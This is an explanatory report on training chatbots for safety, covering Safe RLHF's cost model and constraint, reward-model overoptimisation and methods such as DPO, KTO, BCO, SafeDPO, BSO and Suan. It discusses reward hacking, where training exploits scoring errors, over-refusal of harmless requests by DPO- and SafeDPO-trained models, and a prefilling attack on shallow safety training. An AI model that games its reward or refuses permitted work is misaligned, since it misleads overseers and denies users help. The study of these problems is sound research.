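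The researchers trained an ordinary reward model, R, on the helpfulness comparisons. They used the harmlessness comparisons and the safety ratings to train a *cost model*, C, which gives more harmful replies a higher number. For a pair in which annotators judged reply w more harmful than reply l, the cost model's loss is

−log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s_w × C(w)) − log σ(s_l × C(l)),

where s is +1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the cost of unsafe replies above zero and the cost of safe replies below it.

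These two terms fix the zero point. Suppose both replies are unsafe and have costs of 3 and 1. The three loss terms are 0.13, 0.05 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. Subtracting 2 from both costs would not change a Bradley–Terry loss alone, so the first term is still 0.13. But the second reply now has a cost of −1, which is on the safe side of zero, and the total rises to 1.75.

Dai and colleagues point out that each safety rating is equivalent to another comparison, between the real reply and an imaginary one exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. A rating of "unsafe" means that the real reply is more harmful than the imaginary one, and "safe" means that it is less harmful.

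The numbers of each kind of pair show how much the ratings add:

| Round of training | Both replies safe | One safe, one unsafe | Both replies unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,811 | 4,837 | 13,687 |
| 2 | 18,786 | 5,398 | 6,339 |
| 3 | 27,639 | 3,688 | 1,973 |

In the first round, 44% of pairs contained two unsafe replies, which comparisons alone would not have shown. Dai and colleagues trained one model only on that round's harmlessness comparisons. It correctly predicted 69.5% of the comparisons but only 55.4% of the safety ratings. Its scores for safe and unsafe replies overlapped so much that no cut-off would have separated them well. The cost model from that round, trained on both comparisons and safety ratings, correctly predicted 74.5% of the comparisons and 95.6% of the ratings.

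Scores from Anthropic's reward model, which was trained on comparisons, carried some information about safety. When Bai and colleagues tested the model on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, Facebook's collection of provoked replies, the replies marked harmful scored significantly lower on average than the rest. That difference doesn't show that a filter could tell the two groups apart, because their scores may still overlap too much.

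### Making safety a constraint

Ideally, Dai and colleagues would have maximised helpfulness while keeping the cost of every reply at or below zero. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every possible reply, they put the limit on the average:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0.

The number d sets a safety margin. It was 0 in the first round and 3 in the next two, so the average cost in those two rounds had to be −3 or lower. A limit on the average is weaker than LaMDA's filter, which applied its threshold to each reply. For example, nine replies with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +10 average −3.5, which satisfies the constraint even though one of the ten is unsafe.

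To enforce the limit, the training uses a multiplier, λ, that sets how much the cost counts against the reward. The generator trains to raise R − λC, with a KL penalty as before. Meanwhile, the system keeps a running estimate of the average cost plus d, written J, and updates the multiplier by the rule

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × J,

where α controls the speed of the change. With λ = 1 and α = 0.04, an average cost 2 points over the limit raises λ to 1.08, and one 2 points under the limit lowers it to 0.92. Safety therefore gains weight for as long as the generator breaks the limit and loses weight once the generator has some room to spare. Other developers, including Meta with Llama 2, had to set the balance between such scores by hand.

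Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model that gave harmful replies to about half of their test prompts. The first round of training lowered the predicted harmfulness of its replies. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers tried to provoke harmful replies from the newest model and added the prompts that worked to the training set. One version refused to name an ideal murder weapon but then discussed the merits of small knives and semi-automatic guns. The second round reduced harmful content further, and the third mostly made the replies more helpful while keeping them safe.

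By the end, the share of test replies that annotators marked harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. The final model also gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which means that people would find its reply more helpful than Alpaca's about 89% of the time and less harmful about 80% of the time. The higher helpfulness score makes it unlikely that the model became safe just by refusing everything.

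The researchers also tested parts of the method separately. Annotators agreed with each other less often when they gave one overall preference (62% of the time) than when they judged helpfulness (69%) and harmlessness (67%) separately. Training on the overall preferences made the model more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less. Seven fixed weights between reward and cost all gave worse results than the adjustable multiplier. Using the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, as Sparrow's developers had done, improved harmlessness much less than the full cost model. Ratings separate safe replies from unsafe ones, while comparisons also show which of two safe or two unsafe replies is safer.

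These tests support combining the two kinds of judgement, but they do not explain the whole fall to 2.45%. The final model had three rounds of new data and new attack prompts, while the version trained on overall preferences was trained only on the first round's replies. Each conversation had only one exchange, so the results do not cover the long provocations that Google and Anthropic collected. Annotation for the whole project cost about $70,000.

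### When higher scores stop meaning better replies

Reinforcement learning favours replies that the reward model scores highly, even when the score is a mistake. Bai and colleagues give an example with two replies to a question about how American presidential elections work. In one, the assistant admits that it doesn't know. In the other, it confidently explains that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 of their votes. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270.) The reward models scored the false explanation much higher. Anthropic's staff wrote both replies, which may therefore have differed from the model-written replies used to train the reward models.

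The split-data test described earlier shows such errors accumulating, with two of Anthropic's reward models beginning to disagree after about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust. Bai and colleagues also had people compare versions of the assistant from different points in training, and the gains were well below what the reward model had predicted. Much of this shortfall arose because the crowdworkers' live conversations differed from the training prompts, so not all of it was due to overoptimisation.

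To measure the effect more precisely, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which chose the better reply in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then raised the scores that the smaller models gave and tracked the gold model's score, which stood in for what people really want.

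The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting generator, and a and b are constants fitted to the data:

- sampling n replies and keeping the highest-scoring one: gold score = d(a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × log d)

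When a system picks the best of n replies, the KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 replies and 5.9 for 1,000. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when the system picks from about 150 replies. With about 22,000 replies it drops to 0.75, even though the small reward model's score for the chosen reply keeps rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the sampling formula on up to 1,000 replies and then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. A system that picks from a handful of replies, as a filter usually does, optimizes very little against the reward model.

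Chance errors in the scores explain part of the pattern. The reply that scores highest among many is usually both good and lucky in its error. If the errors vary as much as quality does, only half of the gain in score reflects better quality. But under simple assumptions about the errors, true quality would still rise, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the actual fall mainly to replies unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers far beyond the point where length helps.

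### What reduces overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Four times as much new data improved the results substantially, but going through the same data four times did not help. A larger generator did not overoptimise more than a smaller one.

The widely used KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, since the gold score at any given distance from the starting generator was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, developers still have to find the right place to stop. Dai and colleagues saved several versions of the model during training and chose one with the help of human judgements on a small test set.

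Fresh comparisons should also help. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by b × d × log k. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round.

Later work found the same problem in newer methods and models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also describes how results rise and fall with DPO and similar methods. Correcting for the length of replies did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

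Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, examined how far a generator should move for a given amount of data. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL distance. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons raise log M by only 2.3, so they justify only a little more movement.

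Aouad and colleagues tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, smaller reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed the predicted curve closely, even when random noise reversed a third of the judge's choices. A curve based on log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. They enlarged the data set by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest set covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. The gain may therefore come as much from covering more prompts as from having more comparisons. They worked with sampled replies and did not train a generator.

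Aouad and colleagues cite two other remedies that they did not test: combining several reward models, and lowering a reply's score when the reward model is uncertain about it. Combining models cannot remove an error that they all share. According to the title of a cited paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, such combinations "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", which is another name for exploiting errors in the score.

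None of these remedies corrects the raters' mistakes, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their simulated judge. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work, even though they were instructed to reward honesty. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would therefore favour made-up links, and more comparisons from the same workers would not fix that.

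## Can human judgements train the chatbot with no reward model?

Yes, several methods use people's judgements directly in the chatbot's training loss, and some need only a "safe" or "unsafe" rating for each reply. These methods use less memory and fewer training stages than reinforcement learning with a reward model. But the chatbot learns only from replies people have already judged, and its loss can fall without its replies getting safer.

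### What a bad rating can teach by itself

Supervised fine-tuning can imitate the replies that raters called safe, but it has no use for the unsafe ones. *Unlikelihood training*, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced in 2019 to stop language models from repeating themselves, does the opposite of imitation. For each token in a bad reply, the loss is

−log(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the generator gives to that token. The loss is 2.30 if p is 0.9 and 0.11 if p is 0.1, so training pushes hardest against the words that the generator is most likely to write.

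An "unsafe" rating covers a whole reply, so unlikelihood training lowers the probability of harmless words along with the dangerous advice. For example, reply B to the earlier cleaning question recommends mixing bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner, and training on its rating also makes words such as "bucket" less likely. The rating also doesn't specify what the generator should write instead.

The CRINGE loss, from Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), fills that gap with the generator's own suggestions. At each position in the bad reply, it samples another token from those that the generator currently finds most likely. The loss is then

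−log [exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s⁻))],

where s⁻ is the generator's score for the token in the bad reply and s⁺ is its score for the sampled one. If the bad reply says "You should mix", the alternative to "mix" might be "avoid", but it might also be "combine", and nobody checks. A bad label therefore teaches the generator to fall back on its next choices, which helps only if those are better. Adolphs and colleagues also repeated the process on replies that the generator had newly written, with a classifier to label them. That version needs a separately trained scorer, so it is not direct optimisation.

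SteerLM, from Dong, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023), puts the ratings of a reply in the prompt. In training, the generator sees a conversation and these ratings, and learns to write a reply that fits them. In use, the prompt always specifies high ratings. LaMDA's network learned to grade replies instead of writing them to fit a rating, because its examples put the rating after the reply.

SteerLM can learn from low-rated replies what to leave out when the prompt asks for a high rating. It still needs highly rated replies to similar questions. If raters had marked every reply about cleaning chemicals as unsafe, the generator would have to guess what a safe one looks like. The training also teaches the generator to write unsafe replies on request, which is a risk if users can change the ratings in the prompt. Dong and colleagues trained a separate model to predict ratings and used it to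 label more data, so only a simpler version that used human ratings alone would count as direct optimisation.

### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO starts from the objective in the previous section, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL distance from the starting generator, π₀. For a given prompt, the best generator is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward for reply y. The normalising term Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over every possible reply, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Using this formula, one can rewrite the objective for any generator π as

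β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, and the KL distance is zero only when π and π* are the same, so no other generator does better than π*.

For example, let β be 1 and suppose there are only two possible replies. The starting generator gives the safe reply A a probability of 25% and the unsafe reply B 75%, and their rewards are 2 and 0. The formula multiplies A's probability by e², or 7.39, and leaves B's unchanged. The results, 1.85 and 0.75, add up to a Z of 2.60, so the best generator writes A 71% of the time.

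The next step is to solve the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z.

A developer can compute the first term, because a language model gives a probability for any reply. Computing Z is hopeless for a real chatbot, since the sum runs over every text that it could write. But Z depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for two replies to the same prompt and cancels when one subtracts their rewards:

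r(A) − r(B) = β log[π*(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π*(B)/π₀(B)].

In the example, the two terms on the right are 1.05 and −0.95. Their difference is 2, as it should be.

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only this difference. Rafailov and colleagues therefore substituted it into the usual reward-model loss and replaced π* with π, the generator in training:

−log σ(β log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(other)/π₀(other)]).

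Training on this loss changes the generator directly. The quantity β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] acts as an implied reward, so developers need only the generator and a frozen copy of its starting version. Under the derivation's assumptions and with unlimited data, DPO and reward-model reinforcement learning have the same ideal solution.

### KTO and BCO replace the missing comparison

With a single rating, there is no second reply to cancel Z. A rater who calls reply B unsafe places it below some threshold, but the implied reward alone doesn't show where that threshold is. Comparison-trained scores were unsuitable as a safety filter because they also lacked a zero point. KTO and binary classifier optimisation (BCO) both estimate a reference point, then train the chatbot to raise the implied reward of safe replies above it and lower that of unsafe replies below it.

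Write h for log[π(y)/π₀(y)]. In KTO, the loss for an unsafe reply is

1 − σ(β(z − h)),

and for a safe reply z and h change places. The reference point z is an estimate of the KL distance between the generator and its starting version, which equals the average h of the generator's own replies. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it cheaply by matching prompts with replies to other prompts in the same batch and averaging h, with a minimum of zero. Each rated reply is thus compared with a rough average instead of a partner.

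BCO, from Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), treats the generator as a classifier. Its loss is −log σ(βh − δ) for a safe reply and −log σ(δ − βh) for an unsafe one, where βh is the reply's implied reward and δ is halfway between the average implied rewards of safe and unsafe replies. For a safe and an unsafe reply to the same prompt, the two BCO losses add up to more than the pair's DPO loss, whatever δ is, so lowering the BCO loss lowers an upper limit on the DPO loss.

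Both reference points are approximations, because the true Z differs from prompt to prompt. If the unsafe replies mostly come from questions about drugs and the safe ones from questions about cooking, training with a shared reference point can treat a difference in subject as a difference in reply quality. Jung and colleagues add a reweighting step for data in which the prompts with safe replies differ from those with unsafe replies.

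An example with invented numbers shows what one KTO update does. The generator has three possible replies to the cleaning question, and a rater has marked reply B unsafe. Reply C is also dangerous, but nobody has rated it.

| Reply | Starting generator | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: warns about toxic gas | 40% | 20% | 20.1% |
| B: bleach with ammonia | 20% | 30% | 12.5% |
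| C: bleach with vinegar | 40% | 50% | 67.4% |

Before the update, B is 1.5 times as probable as it was at the start, so h is log 1.5, or 0.41. With β = 1 and z = 0.1, the loss is 1 − σ(0.1 − 0.41), or 0.58. The slope of the loss with respect to B's log-probability is 0.24. The last column shows the result of applying the update, with a learning rate of 4, to the scores that determine the three probabilities. The loss for B falls to 0.36, but the total probability of a dangerous reply barely changes, because nearly all the probability B loses goes to C, which was already the most likely alternative.

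In a real network, B and C would share many internal features, so an update against B might also make C less likely. Even so, a "bad" label doesn't specify which reply should replace the one it discourages, so developers who use KTO or BCO need safe replies to the same kinds of questions in their data.

The two methods also treat extreme cases differently. If an unsafe reply's implied reward is 5 points above the reference point, the KTO loss has a slope of only 0.007, compared with 0.99 for BCO. KTO therefore does little to discourage an unsafe reply that the generator strongly favours. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this protects it from mistaken labels, but it is the wrong way to treat a dangerous reply that has been labelled correctly.

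### Adding safety ratings to DPO

Plain DPO can train a generator on harmlessness comparisons, but if developers use helpfulness comparisons, the preferred reply may be the dangerous one. SafeDPO, from Kim and colleagues (2025), corrects such data with a safety rating for each reply. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, describe its three changes:

- If the more helpful reply is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them, so the safe reply becomes the preferred one.
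- If both replies are unsafe, it drops the pair.
- If one reply is safe and the other is not, it subtracts a margin Δ from the difference inside the DPO loss, so the generator must favour the safe reply more strongly before the loss becomes small.

SafeDPO needs no reward model, cost model or reinforcement learning. At the start of training, the DPO difference is zero, so the push on each pair has a strength of 0.5. Setting Δ = 2 raises this to 0.88 for mixed pairs.

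Dropping pairs can waste a lot of data. Pairs of two unsafe replies were common in the first round of Safe RLHF, and the cost model learned from all of them. SafeDPO would discard them, including every pair for prompts where the generator had produced no safe reply. Those may be the prompts on which the generator most needs training.

Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO) uses the same labels as SafeDPO and also trains only the generator. Nguyen and colleagues subtract a constant C from the reward of every unsafe reply, then repeat the DPO derivation. Z cancels as before, and C times the difference between the two safety labels remains in the formula. With the usual logistic loss, the result is exactly SafeDPO's margin, which Nguyen and colleagues say its inventors added as a rule of thumb.

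They then replace the logistic loss with others that have the same ideal solution but weight the pairs differently. Let R be the exponential of the margin minus the current DPO difference, so R is large when the generator is far from favouring the safe reply strongly enough. SafeDPO gives a pair the weight R/(1 + R), which never exceeds 1. BSO's weight is

(R^(1+λ) + R^(−λ)) / 4.

Both weights are 0.5 when R is 1. When R is 10 and λ is 0.2, SafeDPO's weight is 0.91 and BSO's is 4.1, so mixed pairs count for much more.

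Nguyen and colleagues tested BSO on two small models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, using the safety data from the Safe RLHF project. When scored with that project's reward and cost models, both models' replies were more helpful and more often harmless after training with BSO than with supervised fine-tuning, Safe RLHF, SafeDPO or SACPO, which trains first for helpfulness and then for safety. A language model acting as judge also ranked BSO first for helpfulness and harmlessness on the larger model.

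The gain depends on choosing C and λ carefully. On the small Qwen model, the best value of C was 30, and even then BSO beat SafeDPO only slightly on harmlessness. Results were worse when C was 40 or more, and both qualities collapsed when λ reached 0.6. As written, the formula gives a mixed pair a weight of about 10¹⁵ at the start of training when C is 30 and λ is 0.2. The training also caps the size of each update, so the cap probably matters as much as the formula.

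### Using a helpful model in place of a reward model

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) keeps Safe RLHF's limit on average harm but trains two language models instead of a reward model, a cost model and a chatbot. Its method, primal-dual DPO, needs two sets of comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for harm.

The first learns from the helpfulness comparisons with ordinary DPO. Its implied reward then stands in for a reward model when the second language model learns from the harm comparisons. After some cancelling, the loss for the second model is

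−log σ((β/λ) × (log[π(safer)/π_h(safer)] − log[π(harmful)/π_h(harmful)])),

where π_h is the helpful model and λ sets how much harm counts against helpfulness. The loss is DPO for harmlessness, with the helpful model in place of the starting generator. A larger λ lets the chatbot move further from the helpful model to become safer.

In theory, the method also adjusts λ during training, using people's ratings of new replies as safe or unsafe to check whether the chatbot is within the limit. Du and colleagues considered that too expensive. They tested one version with a fixed λ and another that adjusts λ using Safe RLHF's published cost model, so the second version again relies on one of the auxiliary models.

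They trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model and scored its replies with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, both versions did better than every other method they tried. On the Safe RLHF project's safety test, the fixed version beat SafeDPO and most of the others but only roughly matched a variant of SACPO. Both versions did worse than the final Safe RLHF chatbot. However, the fixed version used less memory, training on one 96-gigabyte processor, while Safe RLHF used eight 80-gigabyte processors.

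The helpful model needed little data. When Du and colleagues trained it on 1% of the roughly 27,000 helpfulness comparisons, the final chatbot's helpfulness score fell only from 0.14 to −0.69, and its harmlessness score rose from 10.6 to 12.1.

The evidence for the adaptive version is harder to interpret. Du and colleagues report that it clearly improves on the fixed one. But in their appendix, at the harm limit they chose, it scored −3.0 for harmlessness and −10.0 for helpfulness, far below the fixed version with λ = 3 on the same test. Raising the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 changed the helpfulness score by almost 6 points, so the results may also vary considerably between runs.

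### When good replies lose probability too

The DPO loss depends only on how much the probability of one reply changes relative to the other, so it can fall while both replies become less likely. Suppose training makes a good reply 0.4 times as probable as before and a bad one 0.01 times as probable. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.53, even though the generator is now less than half as likely to write the good reply. The lost probability must go to other replies, which no rater has judged.

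A drop in a good reply's probability is not always harmful. Any particular long reply has a tiny probability, and some of what it loses may go to the same advice in other words. But Razin, Malladi and colleagues showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) that the lost probability can also go to dangerous replies. When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training pairs often contained two similar refusals, and lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowered the probability of the preferred one.

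Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, found that the probability of preferred replies also fell sharply when they trained a Gemma-2 model with DPO or SafeDPO. Suan, their alternative, has the loss

−log σ(log π(good) − log π(bad) + τ) + β × Σ log cosh(½ log[π(y)/π₀(y)]),

where the sum covers both replies in the pair. The first term separates the good reply from the bad one. The second is zero when a reply's probability has not changed and grows if it moves in either direction, so the good reply cannot lose probability without a cost.

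Suan also stops pushing the good and bad replies apart sooner, because the constant τ, set to 1, reduces the weight of pairs that the generator already gets right. With β = 0.1, once the good reply is about seven times as probable as the bad one, this push is weaker than the second term's maximum pull. Suan needs only pairs with a preferred and a rejected reply, which Cherednichenko and Klypa built from safety ratings, and it uses no auxiliary model beyond the frozen starting generator.

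They tested eight open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. These are averages over all eight models, with four sets of harmful requests, two sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and three tests of general helpfulness:

| Training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 41.8% | 3.0% | 4.05 |
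| DPO | 6.1% | 28.5% | 3.69 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 19.2% | 2.70 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 5.7% | 4.16 |

Suan almost removed the over-refusal that DPO and SafeDPO caused, and it kept the models helpful. When a user asked how to create a harmless virtual virus for teaching, the DPO-trained Mistral model called it illegal and refused, while the Suan-trained one explained how. But harmful requests succeeded nearly twice as often with Suan as with DPO, and more than three times as often as with SafeDPO. Cherednichenko and Klypa describe Suan's safety as superior, which is true only if safety includes over-refusal and helpfulness. SafeDPO's low figure may overstate its safety, because a model whose answers have become useless will also fail to help an attacker.

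The comparison also favours Suan because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned it on three of the tests used in the final comparison, but ran the other methods with their published settings. The hardest tests of SafeDPO have come from the inventors of rival methods. Du and colleagues, for instance, left out an extra round of supervised fine-tuning that SafeDPO's developers recommend.

### Training on the openings of replies

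A chatbot writes from left to right, so its first few words can determine whether it refuses or complies. But DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a reply, so the opening is only a small part of the total when the reply is long. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the opening more weight with a method called POET, which cuts both replies in a pair to the length of the shorter one and then trains as usual.

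To check that a reply's opening matters, Xiao and colleagues cut off 1,000 pairs of replies at various points and had language models complete them. Even when the openings were short, completions of the preferred reply were better than completions of the other one. Longer openings widened the gap, but by less and less.

POET adds no auxiliary model or new setting to tune. Xiao and colleagues tested its effect on safety with 500 harmful requests, after DPO training in which the safer of two replies was always the preferred one. POET raised the share of safe replies from 45.2% to 82.1% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and from 78.3% to 87.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. An automatic safety classifier graded the replies. They did not measure over-refusal in this test, so a habit of opening with a refusal could explain some of the gain.

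Their other experiments suggest that equal length matters at least as much as the emphasis on openings. On a test of general instruction-following, the Mistral model won 12.9% of comparisons after ordinary DPO and 24.7% with POET, corrected for length. Keeping the first half of each reply, whatever its length, gave only 17.2%. An older method that removes the effect of length by selecting tokens at random, without favouring openings, reached 22.4%. Xiao and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons for safety.

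Cutting replies can also remove the evidence for a label. For example, the Safe RLHF chatbot's answer about murder weapons began with a refusal. If a rater preferred a one-line refusal to that answer, POET would cut the answer down to its harmless beginning and train the generator to avoid that beginning. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that POET relies on the better reply remaining better after the cut. On general instruction data, it did so in 91% to 99% of cases, but POET made the model worse in one setting where the rate was 93.8%.

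Another objection to relying on openings comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which found that safety training often changes little beyond the first few tokens. If an attacker supplies the start of a compliant answer, a chatbot trained this way tends to continue it. The paper's remedy was to train on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. POET might leave a chatbot more exposed to this attack, because it concentrates training on the opening, which the attacker controls, but the 500 plain requests could not reveal that. A developer could combine the two methods, using POET for the openings and examples of recovery for what follows.

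### Overoptimisation without a reward model

The implied reward can be wrong, and training can raise it too far, even when there is no separate reward model for the generator to exploit. In their 2024 study of direct methods, Rafailov and colleagues found the rise and fall in quality described in the previous section. They trained generators of three sizes to summarise online posts, using DPO and two related losses with different values of β. Quality often began to fall before the generator had gone through the training data once, so even the usual single pass can be too much.

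They traced the problem to replies that are missing from the data. The comparisons determine how much more probable one reply in each pair should be than the other, but many different generators can match those differences, and some of them give a high probability to text that nobody has judged. Reward-model reinforcement learning at least scores new replies as the generator produces them. Ordinary DPO doesn't sample new replies during training, so it can't detect when the generator starts to write something strange.

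Xiao and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Shi and colleagues that performance does not reliably improve when training raises the implied reward for the preferred replies or widens the gap between good and bad replies. Developers therefore can't rely on these figures alone and need to judge sampled replies during training to know when to stop.

A larger β should keep the generator closer to its starting version, but its effect is not always predictable. Cherednichenko and Klypa varied β for a Llama 3.1 model and found that quality collapsed under DPO at 0.01. At higher values, raising β did not predictably change the generator's distance from its starting version under DPO or SafeDPO, but it always kept the generator closer under Suan.

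Du and colleagues proved that primal-dual DPO comes close to the best possible chatbot within the harm limit, but only if the comparisons cover a wide enough range of replies. They also designed a version that addresses gaps in coverage directly, by collecting new comparisons during training and encouraging the chatbot to try replies that the data do not yet cover. Its guarantee no longer depends on the coverage of the original data, but people must keep judging new replies, and Du and colleagues did not test this version in an experiment.

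## Does a rating or a comparison tell the trainer more?

Which is more useful depends on what the trainer needs to know. A rating shows whether a reply is acceptable, while a comparison can show which of two replies people prefer even when both would get the same rating. A team at NVIDIA collected both kinds of judgement on the same replies for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Reward models trained on either kind did about equally well, and a model trained on both did better. Like nearly all the other experiments, this one measured general quality rather than safety specifically. The most direct evidence on safety is still the Safe RLHF finding that a model trained only on comparisons was poor at separating safe replies from unsafe ones.

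### What each judgement records

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. The usual maximum is 4 grams. One reply gives 6 grams and another gives 12. Both are dangerous, but a rater who has to choose will probably pick 6 grams as the milder error. As in the earlier bleach example, training on that choice favours the 6-gram reply over the 12-gram one, even though both are unacceptable.

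Rating both replies "unsafe" would penalize both, but it would treat the two overdoses as equally bad. A generator that cannot yet write a safe answer to this question could not learn from such ratings which of its errors is less harmful. A finer scale, such as 1 to 7, could show that both replies are unsafe and that one is worse.

A yes-or-no rating also becomes less informative as a chatbot improves. A rating carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely, and less when one is more likely. About 86% of the replies in LaMDA's training data were safe, so each label carried 0.57 bits on average. For the final Safe RLHF chatbot, with 2.45% of replies harmful, the figure would be 0.17 bits. A comparison between two closely matched replies can still carry a full bit, however good the chatbot has become. These figures are upper limits because raters make mistakes. The figures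 also don't measure how much each answer matters. One "unsafe" label on a rare and serious harm may be more useful to the trainer than a hundred preferences about wording.

The usual argument for comparisons is that people use rating scales differently. Suppose a strict rater would give reply A a 3 and reply B a 2, and a lenient rater would give them a 6 and a 5. Both prefer A. But if the strict rater sees only A and the lenient rater sees only B, B scores higher, 5 to 3. Either rater would have ranked A above B if asked to compare them.

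Developers can correct for this by subtracting each rater's average from that person's ratings and dividing by their spread. The correction works well only if all raters see a similar mix of replies. A rater who gets mostly hostile conversations may have a low average for good reason, and the correction would hide that. A corrected rating of zero also means average for that rater rather than acceptable, so the ratings lose part of their value for safety.

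### Do people compare more reliably than they rate?

In principle, two ratings contain all the information in a comparison, since they show which reply scored higher. Suppose a rater mentally gives each reply a noisy score and reports only which score is higher. If the replies are almost equally good, this comparison keeps 64% of the information the two scores held about the gap between them. If the gap is twice the typical error in measuring it, the comparison keeps only 13%. Nearly all raters then give the same answer, so the trainer can't tell a large gap from a very large one.

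People do not seem to make comparisons this way. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, seven tasks, including estimating distances between cities, guessing ages from photographs and rating advertising taglines. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 100 people either to give a number for every item or to pick the higher of two items. When the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons, these contained more errors than the direct comparisons in all seven tasks. For distances, the error rate was 46% for the converted answers and 17% for the direct comparisons. People who compared also finished sooner, though they had only one answer to give for each pair.

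The difference was smaller in the two tasks that had no correct answer, which are the most like judging a chatbot. For these, Shah and colleagues measured how often people disagreed with each other. For taglines, the rate was 31% with converted ratings and 29% with direct comparisons. For the relevance of image-search results, it was 27% with converted ratings and 22% with direct comparisons.

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) found no clear advantage for either ratings or comparisons in judging machine translations. Sixteen people rated 800 translations from German into English on a five-point scale, and fourteen people compared the same translations in 400 pairs. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.23 for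 the ratings and 0.24 for the comparisons. Correcting for differences in how people used the scale raised the figure for ratings to 0.28.

Some items appeared twice, so Kreutzer and colleagues could also check whether each rater was consistent. Raters were more consistent when comparing (0.51) than when rating (0.40), but with so few raters, chance could explain the difference. They found comparisons slightly easier on average, and mainly struggled to choose between translations that were similar or similarly bad.

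The two formats can also produce different winners. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked 13 crowdworkers to rate 1,000 chatbot replies from 1 to 7, and another 13 to compare the same replies in 500 pairs, with ties allowed. After three people's judgements were combined for each item, the ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs. Only 14.2% were reversals, where the ratings favoured one reply and the comparisons favoured the other. In the remaining cases, one format produced a tie and the other produced a winner.

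The 59.4% figure makes the formats look less compatible than they are, because people disagree even when they answer the same question. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the combined choices of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side reported a tie. By the same rule, the ratings and the comparisons agreed about 63% of the time. Combined judgements are less noisy than one person's, so the format probably accounts for some of the disagreement, but much of it would have occurred even if everyone had used the same format.

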